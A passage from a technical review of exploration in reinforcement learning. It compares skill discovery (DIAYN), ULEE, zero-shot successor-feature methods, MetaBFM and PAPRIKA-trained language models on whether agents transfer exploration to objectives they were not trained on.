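where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right number and p is the chance of drawing it. With ten skills, p is 0.1. The agent earns nothing if the discriminator can only guess, and log 10 ≈ 2.3 per step if it is certain. Each skill therefore earns most in states that the other skills avoid. The algorithm also encourages random actions, which pushes the skills further apart, since a skill that acts randomly near another one is hard to recognise.

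The half cheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and the four-legged Ant learned to walk in curves. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that scored best on each robot's standard reward and trained it further on that reward. On all three robots they tried, this was faster than learning from scratch, though the comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills.

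In a harder test, Ant had to visit five points in a fixed order. It did better when the discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass, because the skills then had to differ in where the robot went rather than, for example, how it held its legs. This was an early sign that what counts as a goal affects which outside rewards the training helps with.

### Learning to adapt from self-made rewards

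DIAYN gives an agent several ways to behave but doesn't train it to work out which one scores well on a new reward. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues added that training. They ran DIAYN, threw away the skills and kept the discriminator, which supplies one reward function for each z. They then trained an agent on these rewards with MAML, a meta-RL method for finding initial weights from which a little further training produces a good policy.

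Their theory explains why self-made goals should be spread evenly. Suppose the agent must end an episode in an unknown goal state, and it follows the same random policy in every episode until it succeeds. If that policy ends in state s with probability ρ(s), finding a goal there takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average. If the goal is in state s with probability p(s), the expected search time is

Σ_s p(s) / ρ(s)

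The average number of episodes needed to reach the goal is lowest when ρ(s), the probability of visiting state s, is proportional to √p(s), where p(s) is the probability that s is the goal. For two states with goal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy visits them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and needs 1.8 episodes on average, compared with 2 for an even split. If the goal probabilities are reversed, the same policy needs 2.7 episodes, while the even split still needs 2.

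Gupta and colleagues prove that the even split minimizes the worst-case search time, and that an objective like DIAYN's can produce evenly spread goals. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects and that the agent remembers nothing until it finds the goal. The memory assumption is a severe restriction, since remembering which boxes have been opened nearly halves the search for a prize hidden in one of twenty.

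The agent was tested on steering a point to a position, running at a given speed as the half cheetah, and walking to a position as Ant. Pre-training on self-made rewards helped it learn these tasks faster than starting from scratch or from a policy trained on a novelty bonus. This pre-training also often beat pre-training on handwritten tasks whose distribution didn't match the test tasks. Surprisingly, rewards from a discriminator with random, untrained weights also sped up learning for the point and for Ant.

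The environment's dynamics never changed in these tests, so knowledge of the dynamics could account for much of the gain. The result with random rewards supports this explanation, since even an arbitrary reward can teach an agent how its body moves. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method by running skill discovery and meta-learning together, so the self-made tasks changed as the agent improved.

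### The four parts of ULEE

The most thorough recent test of such an agent on outside rewards comes from Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*. The method, ULEE, has four parts, which work in turn on each new environment:

1. A goal-search policy moves through the environment for two episodes of 256 steps, and every fifteenth state it visits becomes a candidate goal. It is an adversary of the agent in training, because it earns more reward for reaching states that the agent would find harder to reach.
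2. A difficulty predictor estimates how hard each candidate would be for the agent.
3. A selection rule picks a random candidate of middling difficulty, between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are none, it picks from all the candidates.
4. The agent itself, an in-context learner like RL², plays a series of episodes with that goal. Training raises its total reward over the series, and its success rate becomes new data for the difficulty predictor.

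The agent sees only its surroundings, its last action and the reward for that action. It is never given a description of the goal, so it must search for whatever brings reward. Most autotelic agents, like the agent that Stooke and colleagues trained in XLand, receive their goal as an input instead. A policy that needs a goal as an input is of little use when nobody can describe the goal, or when the description is unlike those it was trained on. After pre-training, only the agent is tested.

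ULEE defines a goal's difficulty as 1 minus the agent's success rate in the last five episodes of a series, when the agent has had time to adapt. Many earlier methods measure success without allowing that time. Suppose the agent reaches goal A in 5% of its first episodes and 60% of its last five, and goal B in 50% of its first episodes and all of its last five. Based on the first episodes, A has a difficulty of 0.95 and seems too hard, while B has a difficulty of 0.5 and seems ideal. Based on the last five, A's difficulty is 0.4 and B's is 0. The agent has more to learn from A because it already masters B within each series.

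Measuring a goal's difficulty after the agent has adapted also keeps the goals that exploration helps the agent reach, which it usually misses at first and reaches later. Pappalardo compared ULEE with a version that measured difficulty in single episodes with the memory cleared. ULEE's advantage grew as the test tasks became harder.

### How ULEE did on outside goals

The tests used XLand-MiniGrid, a grid version of XLand that runs much faster. Each environment was a 13-by-13 grid divided into four or six rooms, and the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area. Each environment had a goal and hidden rules about objects, such as one that turns a ball into a key when the agent picks up the ball. In the "Trivial" tasks, the agent could reach the goal without triggering any rule. In the "Small" tasks, it had to trigger up to two rules first, and other rules could lead to dead ends.

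ULEE trained for 5 billion steps without the environments' own rewards. Its self-made goals were object counts, and the agent succeeded when the grid contained the same number of each kind of object as in the goal state. The outside goals were of 13 types, such as holding a certain object or getting one object to the left of another. Pappalardo set aside 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects for testing.

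Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many of the held-out goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN on all three benchmarks. By the 30th episode, its average return had risen by up to a factor of three. Reaching a goal faster earns more in these environments, so some of this rise may come from taking a shorter route to a goal it had already found. Versions of ULEE with a random goal-search policy improved early on and then stopped improving.

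In two of the three benchmarks, ULEE earned no reward on 60% of tasks, even after adapting, possibly because its memory covers only 256 steps, the length of one full episode, so it can't keep track of a long series of failed searches. With further training on 2,048 fixed test tasks, it stayed ahead of DIAYN and of agents trained from scratch for up to a billion steps, but no method solved 80% of the tasks in the two harder benchmarks.

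Many of these outside goals are new kinds of objective. ULEE's own goals are based on object counts, which don't depend on where the objects are, so it could never have set itself the goal "the ball is left of the key". Other outside goals are much closer to its own. Picking up a key removes it from the grid and changes the counts, so "hold the key" resembles a goal the agent may have practised. The main results pool all 13 goal types, so they don't show whether ULEE did better on the goals closer to its own.

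Outside rewards also had a small influence on ULEE's design. Pappalardo chose its settings partly based on its scores on tasks from the training set, which had the same types of goal as the test tasks. This tuning was limited, and the agent never learned from those scores.

### Why the choice of self-made goals matters

Pappalardo also trained a second version of ULEE on a different kind of goal, which required the agent to reproduce the exact layout of the grid, including its own position. Both versions trained in the same four-room environments and were then tested on standard MiniGrid tasks with other layouts. In the unlocking tasks, the agent must open a locked door, in some cases to pick up an object behind it, while in the empty rooms it only has to walk to a goal square. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over four training runs, of the average return after 20 episodes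 of adaptation.

| Task | Random policy | ULEE, count goals | ULEE, layout goals | DIAYN, count goals | DIAYN, layout goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| UnlockPickUp | 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| BlockedUnlockPickUp | 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.19 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| DoorKey-8x8 | 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
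| Empty-8x8 | 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.72 ± 0.42 |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.36 | 0.39 ± 0.40 | 0.73 ± 0.42 |
| EmptyRandom-8x8 | 0.24 | 0.49 ± 0.30 | 0.61 ± 0.33 | 0.18 ± 0.23 | 0.77 ± 0.34 |
| EmptyRandom-16x16 | 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.31 | 0.29 ± 0.34 | 0.59 ± 0.32 |

In UnlockPickUp, the version trained on counts scored 0.68 and the version trained on layouts scored 0.00, but the layout version had the higher mean in all four empty-room tasks. The two versions differed only in how their goals were defined, so neither the network nor the amount of practice can explain why the ranking reversed.

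The goals themselves may explain this. Walking across a room doesn't change the object counts, so an agent with count goals has to do something to the objects, such as picking up a key. An agent with layout goals can succeed just by standing in the right cell, and it gets plenty of practice at going to places. Layout goals that also require moving an object are harder to reach, because every other object must be in exactly the right place too.

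The evidence is much stronger for the unlocking tasks than for the empty rooms. The gap of 0.68 in UnlockPickUp is about nine times its standard error. In the two larger empty rooms, the gap is 0.30 and the standard errors are about 0.20 and 0.16, so chance could explain some of it. But DIAYN also did better in all four empty rooms when it trained on layouts, which makes the pattern more believable.

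These results support the fitted-habits hypothesis. ULEE had no outside reward, but its own goals formed a reward family, and what it learned suited that family. In the largest room with a random starting point, the count version scored 0.17, barely more than a random policy's 0.15. An agent with a broadly useful exploration skill should find a square in an empty room faster than that.

The effect of the goals can fade with further training. When Pappalardo trained both versions on the outside rewards of the four-room "Small" tasks, the count version did better at first, but after 5 billion more steps the difference was negligible.

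None of these tests can show a general drive to explore, because ULEE's training nearly always included a hidden goal it could find, which gave it good reason to search in every new environment. In a test where searching could only lose reward, the two versions would be useful controls for each other. If one kept handling objects and the other kept walking around, they would be repeating old habits. A general drive should lead both to look for information, whichever goals they had practised.

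### Goals set in words

Language can describe far more goals than object counts can, so using it might avoid the limits of a narrow reward family. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested autotelic agents in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a simulated world that agents observe and act on through text. Each goal was a phrase that could appear in the room's description, such as "a substance called water". After each episode, a program called the social peer listed which of 14 chosen goals the agent had achieved, and the agent learned from these as if it had been aiming for them.

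The basic agent averaged 71.9 over ten training runs. An agent that preferred goals of medium difficulty and kept exploring after each attempt averaged 87.3. On the hardest goals, which involved freezing or boiling water, the basic agent averaged 50.5 and the other agent averaged 76.4, though individual results varied widely.

The agent failed when its set of goals became much broader. When the social peer listed everything the agent had achieved, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, many about containers inside other containers, and scored 0 on the original 14. Teodorescu and colleagues stopped this run halfway, but found that useful examples had become too rare for the agent to learn from. An agent assigned the 14 goals and 100 impossible ones with made-up words scored 67.7, close to the basic agent's score. Attempting the impossible goals still produced varied behaviour, and the social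 peer picked out the useful parts.

This experiment tested the agents on goals they had trained on, in the same kitchen. It shows how the choice of goals affects learning but doesn't measure transfer to outside rewards. Teodorescu and colleagues leave generalisation to future work.

A pre-trained language model can invent its own goals, but these too are of a particular kind. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that, when free to choose its own tasks, decided to write a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for prime numbers or perfect squares. These are common exercises in the text such models train on. The agent chose different tasks when a user asked for more novelty.

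*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that practises on tasks set by the language model Gemini. Gemini can favour tasks from which the agent is likely to learn, and the researchers adjusted the scoring to match human preferences. This should make the practice more useful to people, but it also brings the self-made goals closer to the ones people are likely to test, so success on such tests would be weaker evidence of transfer to unrelated rewards.

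Agents that can experiment freely may still fail at a goal set from outside. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a target structure and several episodes to work out how to build it from blocks. Neither the leading language models of the time nor agents trained from scratch solved any of the non-trivial tasks, and the researchers point to poor exploration as a cause.

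In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results when agents had much longer to explore. They left 13 agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent had a body, memory files and no assigned task. The agents climbed hills, built towers and tested how far they could throw things. Afterwards, they generally did better than inexperienced agents on four goals they had not been given before, such as building the tallest possible tower in a limited time.

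Here too, the agents' choice of activities affected what they learned. All 13 started under the same conditions, but one spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. It was the only one that never recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and it never got onto a raised platform.

The improvement came largely from knowledge of the island. When Cloos and colleagues deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse on the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved its performance. The tests used the same island, so the agents could use these notes directly. The instructions had also described the agents as curious and interested in exploring, so their activity isn't evidence that training gave them a drive to explore. To test for exploration skill, researchers could move the agents to a different island and let them keep only their notes on how to investigate.

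## Meta-trained agents given objectives they never trained on

ULEE trained on goals it generated itself, but most meta-RL agents train on rewards that people write. People can write only a limited range of rewards, and a user may later want something outside that range. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2018, though most early tests changed the objective less than a reader might expect.

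### Early tests and how much they changed

Gupta and colleagues introduced MAESN, a method for structured exploration. An ordinary policy explores by adding fresh randomness to every action, so a robot that moves left may turn right a step later. MAESN draws one random vector per episode and feeds it to the policy, which turns it into a plan for the whole episode. On a new task, further training adjusts only the mean and spread of the distribution that supplies these vectors.

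The tests used three families of tasks: a gripper had to push a block to a target without knowing which of several blocks to push, a wheeled robot had to drive to a hidden position, and Ant had to walk to one. MAESN trained on 100 tasks per family, with a reward that rose steadily as the block or robot approached its target. In the tests, the agent received a constant penalty until it came close to the target. MAESN learned new tasks faster than RL², learning from scratch, and VIME, which rewards information gain. It was the only method that adapted well on the Ant tasks. In block pushing, learning from scratch eventually came close to MAESN's performance.

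The reward function changed between training and testing only in how much guidance it gave, and the targets came from the same distribution. Gupta and colleagues argue that good exploration picks at random among useful behaviours and leaves out those that are never useful. This is efficient within one family of tasks but risky outside it, because a robot that has learned to drive somewhere in every episode has also learned not to stand still, which another reward might require.

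Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, also trained with detailed rewards and tested with sparse ones. Their network learned to give intrinsic rewards to a new agent that had only 4,000 steps to practise. These agents succeeded more often than agents trained on hand-designed detailed rewards, but this result comes from tasks that varied only in position, such as pressing a button in a new place.

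In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhao, Abbeel and James objected to calling such variations new tasks. They compared meta-RL with multi-task pre-training, a simpler method that trains one policy on all the training tasks together, then continues training it on the new task. Among the meta-RL methods, Reptile searches for initial weights that adapt quickly with further training, while PEARL keeps its weights fixed and infers the task from recent experience.

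| Benchmark | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a Procgen game | Up to 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | Multi-task pre-training did best, and RL² did not improve with practice |
| RLBench, robot-arm tasks | 10 tasks | One new task, in each of five splits | Multi-task pre-training matched Reptile and beat PEARL and learning from scratch |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | Five new games | Learning from scratch was competitive with every other method |

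PEARL also failed to improve with practice on the new robot tasks and games. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it never learned to use its experience, because a single image was enough to tell the training tasks apart. If so, PEARL didn't need to explore to identify the reward during training, and its failure is weak evidence about agents that did need to. RL² was tested only on Coinrun, where every level has the same objective.

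*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) keeps the design of RL² but adds to the network's inputs. During each trial, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the value of every action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The network receives these estimates and a count of how often the agent has tried each action, along with the usual history. Many standard exploration rules use only values and counts. Since such rules don't depend on what the reward is for, the network might learn one that still works outside its training tasks.

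In bandits with an unfamiliar distribution of payout chances, RL³ scored 434.9 over 500 pulls and RL² scored 430.2, a small gap given standard errors of 2.8. The difference was clearer in 13-by-13 grids with obstacles, slippery tiles and deadly tiles. RL³ did better on all five altered versions of the grids, including one with goals only in the corners. When most actions no longer slipped at random, it earned 80% more points than RL².

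All these grids still had a goal to reach, so the tests varied the parameters of one family of tasks. The value estimates also indicate the best route the agent knows, which helps it exploit what it has already found. Higher scores outside the training distribution are therefore not clear evidence of better exploration.

### Zero-shot RL and successor features

Zero-shot RL takes another approach, in which the agent trains without outside rewards and works out a policy when a reward function arrives. Most of these methods use successor features, which Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*. The method describes each state s by a list of d numbers, the features φ(s), and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

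r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz = φ₁(s)z₁ + … + φ_d(s)z_d

The vector z holds the weights, so it specifies the reward function. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the features the agent expects to collect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, with later steps counting for less:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected total reward is ψ(s, a)ᵀz. Suppose the two features record whether the agent is on blue floor or grey floor. Policy A has successor features of 6 for blue and 2 for grey, and policy B has 3 and 0. If only blue floor gives a reward, z is (1, 0), and A is better, with 6 to B's 3. If each step on grey floor also gives −2, z is (1, −2), and B is better, with 3 to A's 2. The agent can compare the policies this way without having trained on either reward.

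During training, the agent practises on many vectors z and learns a policy π_z for each. Researchers call the result a behaviour foundation model, or BFM. To use it on a new reward, the agent needs the z that best fits a set of observed rewards r_i in states s_i, which it finds by minimising

Σ_i (r_i − φ(s_i)ᵀz)²

Standard methods need a large set of reward-labelled states in advance. Rupf and colleagues let the agent collect them itself. It starts with a broad distribution over z and updates it after every reward. One version uses Thompson sampling, drawing a z from the current distribution and following π_z. In the example, the agent learns z₁ but not z₂ from a reward of 1 on blue floor. Some draws will have a high z₂ and send the agent to the grey floor, where it discovers the penalty, and such draws then become rare.

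Rupf and colleagues also prove that an optimistic version's regret over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and that the agent has learned its successor features and policies perfectly.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes how an agent optimises an approximation of the reward when the features can't express it exactly. For example, no weighting of blue floor and grey floor can express "touch blue, then grey". The choice of features therefore matters a great deal. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) found only one method of constructing features that worked reliably with successor features. Forward-backward representations, which need no separate method for choosing features, did best overall.

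In theory, forward-backward representations can express any reward. But *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls their training only "pseudo reward-free", because the agent still trains on reward vectors. Like ULEE's goals, these training rewards form a family, though a much broader one. A reward that no designer wrote down may still be close to one the agent has trained on.

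### How MetaBFM combines three kinds of behaviour

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural foundation model (BFM) with meta-RL. They argue that new environments are becoming easy to generate while useful reward functions remain hard to design, so an agent should be able to learn varied behaviour from a few objectives. Their experiments with the resulting agent, MetaBFM, are the most direct test so far of meta-trained agents on objectives outside their training rewards.

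An ordinary BFM can't distinguish between environments, so one trained in several averages its actions across them. MetaBFM adds a network that estimates the current dynamics from recent states and actions. This network learns by predicting which action led from one step to the next and what the next step will look like, so it needs no rewards. Grigsby and colleagues tried a similar addition on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements. The position error was 117.2 for a BFM trained under constant conditions and 132.7 for one trained under varying wind and gravity. Adding the dynamics estimate reduced the error under varying conditions to 121.5.

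The part of MetaBFM that picks actions, called the actor, trains to minimise

L = −E[(1 − α) Q_SF(s̄, a, z) + α Q_R(τ̄, a, z, α, β)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the loss. The minus sign means that a smaller loss corresponds to a higher value in the brackets.
- E is an average over stored experience, randomly drawn values of z, α and β, and the actor's own choices of action a.
- s̄ is the current state together with the estimate of the dynamics, and τ̄ is the history of such states and the actions taken in them.
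- z is the reward vector, and Q_SF(s̄, a, z) = ψ(s̄, a, z)ᵀz is the total reward expected under it.
- Q_R is the expected total of a different reward, (1 − β)r_i + βr_e, where r_i is intrinsic and r_e is the extrinsic reward supplied for training.
- α and β are dials between 0 and 1. The actor receives both as inputs, so a user can change them after training.

The intrinsic reward has two parts. One is a novelty bonus that starts afresh in each trial and shrinks as the agent revisits similar states, and the other is the error in predicting the previous step. The main settings of the dials give three modes:

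| Mode | α | β | What the agent tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot inference | 0 | 0 | Reward under its current estimate of z |
| Exploration | 1 | 0 | Intrinsic reward |
| Reward-following | 1 | 1 | Extrinsic reward, as in ordinary meta-RL |

The network multiplies the extrinsic reward input by β, so the actor receives extrinsic rewards directly only in reward-following mode. In zero-shot inference, a separate calculation estimates z from the rewards and passes it to the actor. In exploration mode, the rewards don't affect what the agent does.

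### ColorGrid: varying environments and rewards separately

Grigsby and colleagues built ColorGrid to separate new environments from new rewards. Each cell of a grid gives a hidden reward, and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. A hidden shuffle also changes the position the agent observes, so stepping into the next cell can look like a jump across the grid. Researchers can change either the shuffle or the rewards while keeping the other fixed.

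In a 9-by-9 grid, an agent like RL² had to train on many shuffles and many reward functions to do well on new ones. An ordinary BFM adapted to new rewards as long as the shuffle stayed the same, but failed when trained on several shuffles. Both agents learned from data collected by a random policy, which Grigsby and colleagues admit is slightly unfair to meta-RL.

MetaBFM combined the abilities of the other two methods. With few training rewards, its zero-shot mode avoided the overfitting seen in meta-RL, and with many, its reward-following mode matched meta-RL. The test rewards were new, but they came from the same family as the training rewards, because every reward function in ColorGrid assigns random numbers to cells.

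In a 5-by-5 version with sparse rewards, agents that used a high α to explore and then lowered it did better than agents that kept α at 0. While exploring, the first group found rewards that let them estimate z, and they used the estimate in later episodes.

### Wind: goals in a missing quadrant

In Wind, the agent moves across a plane towards a hidden goal while a hidden wind pushes it off course. The training goals lay on a circle around the starting point, with none in the upper-left quadrant. MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-RL on goals in the other three quadrants. On goals in the upper-left quadrant, its zero-shot mode did much better than meta-RL and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training trials had lasted only three.

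A goal in the missing quadrant is the same kind of goal the agent trained on, in a new location. It also takes little searching to find, because the reward is e^(−distance), plus 1 at the goal. With the goal one unit away, the agent receives about 0.37 per step at the start and about 0.14 on the opposite side of the circle, so every move gives some information about where the goal is. The meta-RL agent probably had enough information to find the goal but had learned to interpret that information as if no goal could be in that quadrant, much as a wrong prior raises a bandit agent's regret.

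### Walker: trained only to walk

Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent to walk using 10,000 versions of Walker, a simulated body, with different feet, joints, motors and ground friction. The only training reward was for walking forward at 1 metre per second or faster with the torso upright and at least 1.2 metres high. They then gave the agent unfamiliar bodies and six reward functions: the original, two similar ones (standing and running), and three for behaviour the training reward had never encouraged.

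On the original reward, the reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-RL, and zero-shot inference did noticeably worse. The order reversed for walking backward, crouching and crouch-walking. Ordinary meta-RL failed to follow these rewards, while zero-shot inference kept improving well past the two episodes of a training trial.

Even a little exploration would have helped a great deal with the reward for walking backward. That reward is zero for walking forward at 1 metre per second, half the maximum for standing still, and the maximum for walking backward at 1 metre per second. An agent that stopped walking could therefore have earned about 500 of 1,000 points.

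This failure is less damaging to the general-drive hypothesis than it looks. The hypothesis concerns agents trained on many different goals, but the meta-RL agent in Walker had trained on thousands of bodies and only one reward function. Its training therefore encouraged it to identify its body but not its reward. The zero-shot mode had trained on many reward vectors, so the comparison between the two also reflects how many objectives each had trained on.

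### ML45: new manipulation tasks

Meta-World's ML45 benchmark comes closer to that test because its training tasks have many different goals. A robot arm trains on 45 kinds of manipulation, such as opening doors and pressing buttons, and is then tested on five others. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, says the agent has to acquire general skills and combine them in new ways. *Meta-World* reports some generalisation to the five held-out tasks, with RL² ahead of the other methods tested.

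Such transfer can be uneven, as shown by results on ML10, a smaller version with ten training tasks. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports that MAML succeeded in 21.0% of attempts at training tasks and 13.2% at new ones. After learning to open doors, it closed them in 42% of attempts, which the paper attributes to the shared mechanism. But after learning to close drawers, it opened them in only 4% of attempts, so training on the same object is evidently not enough. Closing a door may have been easier because the arm only has to push.

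Newer methods have improved on older ones in these benchmarks. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) reports that its method had the highest average test performance of the nine compared. Like zero-shot RL, the method represents rewards as weighted sums of learned features and updates the weights as rewards arrive, but it learns the features from the training tasks' rewards.

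MetaBFM did about as well as ordinary meta-RL on the 45 training tasks, but it failed on the five held-out tasks in both modes that Grigsby and colleagues tried, reward-following and zero-shot inference. They also varied how widely Thompson sampling searched in the zero-shot mode, but success stayed near zero at every setting. These results come from a single training run, whereas the other MetaBFM experiments used at least three.

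One possible reason is that the agent lacked the physical skills. To test the agent on an objective that needed only familiar movements, Grigsby and colleagues added a new reward to all 50 environments. The gripper had to reach a hidden point, and the reward rose as it approached, with a bonus for coming within 5 centimetres. They chose points near places the gripper had visited in exploration mode, so the agent could reach them.

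| Mode | Movement over a trial | Success at reaching the hidden point |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Kept visiting new regions of the workspace | Near chance |
| Reward-following | Mostly repeated its first attempt | Near chance |
| Zero-shot inference | Changed as its estimate of z changed | Improved well beyond two episodes, the length of a training trial |

The exploration mode had the widest coverage but did no better than chance, even though it could reach the kinds of places where the targets were. It might pass close to a target and receive a high reward, but the reward would not make it stay or return, because it sought only novelty. A researcher who measured only coverage would have rated it the best explorer. One who measured only success would have seen no difference between exploration and reward-following, even though the exploration mode kept moving to new places and the reward-following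 mode hardly changed its behaviour.

The exploration mode's failure follows partly from its design, since rewards can't affect its actions. The mode clearly shows that an agent can cover an environment without using what it finds, but it doesn't show an agent trying to use its discoveries and failing. In the sparse ColorGrid test, exploration helped because the agent then switched to a mode that used the rewards it had found. Coverage is also a narrow measure on ML45, where it records the gripper's position. An arm can sweep over the whole table without turning a handle or picking anything up.

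The reward-following mode is more informative because it did receive the new rewards. Meta-World's own reaching task is normally among the 45 used for training, so the agent had probably practised reaching hidden points. But it had not practised reaching one beside a door or a drawer, where training had always rewarded something else. It may have recognised the objects and carried on with the old task. The objective would then be a new combination of familiar parts, which the learned routine still could not handle.

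### Where MetaBFM's exploration came from

MetaBFM's designers built in its exploration, as C-BET's did, so its success on new rewards doesn't support the general-drive hypothesis. The exploration mode kept visiting new places on ML45 because it had trained on an intrinsic reward for doing so. The zero-shot mode varies its behavior through Thompson sampling, and Grigsby and colleagues set the spread of its samples by hand. On the ML45 training tasks, a narrow spread made the agent settle early and stop improving, while a wider one lowered its success in the second episode but let it keep improving through 25 episodes.

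People also chose when to use each mode. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that a user may need validation tasks or some other rule to set α and β. In Walker, zero-shot inference was the better mode for crouching but the worse one for walking, and the agent could not choose between the modes itself.

Only the reward-following mode could have learned to explore from the training goals alone, and on ML45 it mostly repeated its first attempt. This is weak evidence against a general drive to explore, since 45 kinds of manipulation are a fairly varied set of goals. But the agent may have been able to learn most of what it needed to know about each training task by seeing the table, so it had little reason to learn to explore. A better test would use the same objects for many different objectives, so that the agent had to discover from the rewards which one applied.

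## Language models trained to gather information and tested on new tasks

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, mostly using human writing. It can be given its goal in a sentence, whereas a robot arm given an unfamiliar reward must work out what to do from numbers alone. As an agent, a language model writes a question or command, reads the reply and writes the next one. Like an RL² agent, it adapts while its weights stay fixed, using the growing text of the exchange, known as its context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

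Two recent studies of language models trained to gather information seem to disagree. One found that training a model on games that require gathering information often helped it in games left out of the training. The other concluded that curiosity does not transfer from one domain to another.

### Training on nine games and testing on a tenth

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of text games for a training method they call PAPRIKA.

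| Game group | Hidden fact | How the agent finds it | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A person, thing or idea | Yes-or-no questions | 20 |
| Guess my city | A city | Open questions | 20 |
| Customer service | The cause of a fault | Questions and suggested fixes | 20 |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | Interviews and searches | 20 |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | Guesses, with feedback on each letter | 6 |
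| Mastermind | A four-digit code | Guesses, with counts of matching digits | 12 |
| Cellular automata | A rule for changing strings of 0s and 1s | Proposed rules, compared with the right outputs | 6 |
| Battleship | Three ships on a grid | Shots at single cells | 20 |
| Minesweeper | Mines on a grid | Uncovering cells | 20 |
| Best-arm selection | The bandit arm with the highest average payout | 20 pulls, then an answer | 21 |

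The training has three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, plays each training task 20 times, or 100 times in Mastermind. A high randomness setting makes its games vary.
2. For each task, the designers pair the game that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen game that failed or took far longer.
3. The model first learns to imitate successful games, then trains on the pairs to prefer the better game.

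The last step uses a form of direct preference optimisation. For a game h, let d(h) be the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to make its own moves in that game than the original model was. For a better game w and a worse game l, training raises

log σ(β[d(w) − d(l)])

where β is a positive constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both d(w) and d(l) are zero and σ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the moves in w and halves that of the moves in l, the difference is log 4, and with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8. The model also continues to imitate the better games during this step.

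Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% relative to its original value, using only 17,181 successful games and 5,260 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues also trained the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations, which made it worse at the games. This suggests that PAPRIKA's gains don't come simply from more practice with long exchanges. However, they suspect that the conversation training damaged the model, which would make this comparison a weak control.

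Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups of tasks and tested it on the tenth. Its success at best-arm selection rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although it had not trained on any bandits. They report gains on every left-out group in a representative set, but the gain in Mastermind was minimal. They don't expect the method to help with every new game and acknowledge it could worsen performance on some.

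The bandit result is a large improvement from a low starting point. The best arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and each of the others with a probability of at most 0.4. With five arms, a player who pulled each arm four times and named the one that paid most often would be right about 76% of the time. If the test also had five arms, the trained model still did worse than this rule. In another bandit test, which measured regret, PAPRIKA beat the original model when there were few arms, but its advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew.

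Like Wordle, Mastermind gives the player feedback on each guess, but the feedback shows only totals, not which symbols are right. If the code is 1706 and the guess is 1608, the feedback is that two digits are in the right place and one is in the wrong place. The model must combine several such clues to rule out codes. A small model may fail at this even if it has learned to choose informative guesses, so the Mastermind result is weak evidence that exploration skill failed to transfer.

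### What the left-out games have in common

"Find the best arm" is a new kind of objective on the ladder of held-out goals if the training family is defined as a list of nine games. But nearly all ten groups also fit a broader description, "find a hidden fact in a limited number of turns", and under that definition the objective is not new. PAPRIKA's result is therefore good evidence of transfer within a broad family, but much weaker evidence of transfer across unrelated rewards.

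The games' instructions also tell the model to gather information. In the bandit game, for example, they ask it to choose buttons that will help it identify the best one. These choices don't count towards its score, so it gives up no reward by exploring. A model can therefore do better by exploring more skilfully, even if it doesn't tend to explore unprompted.

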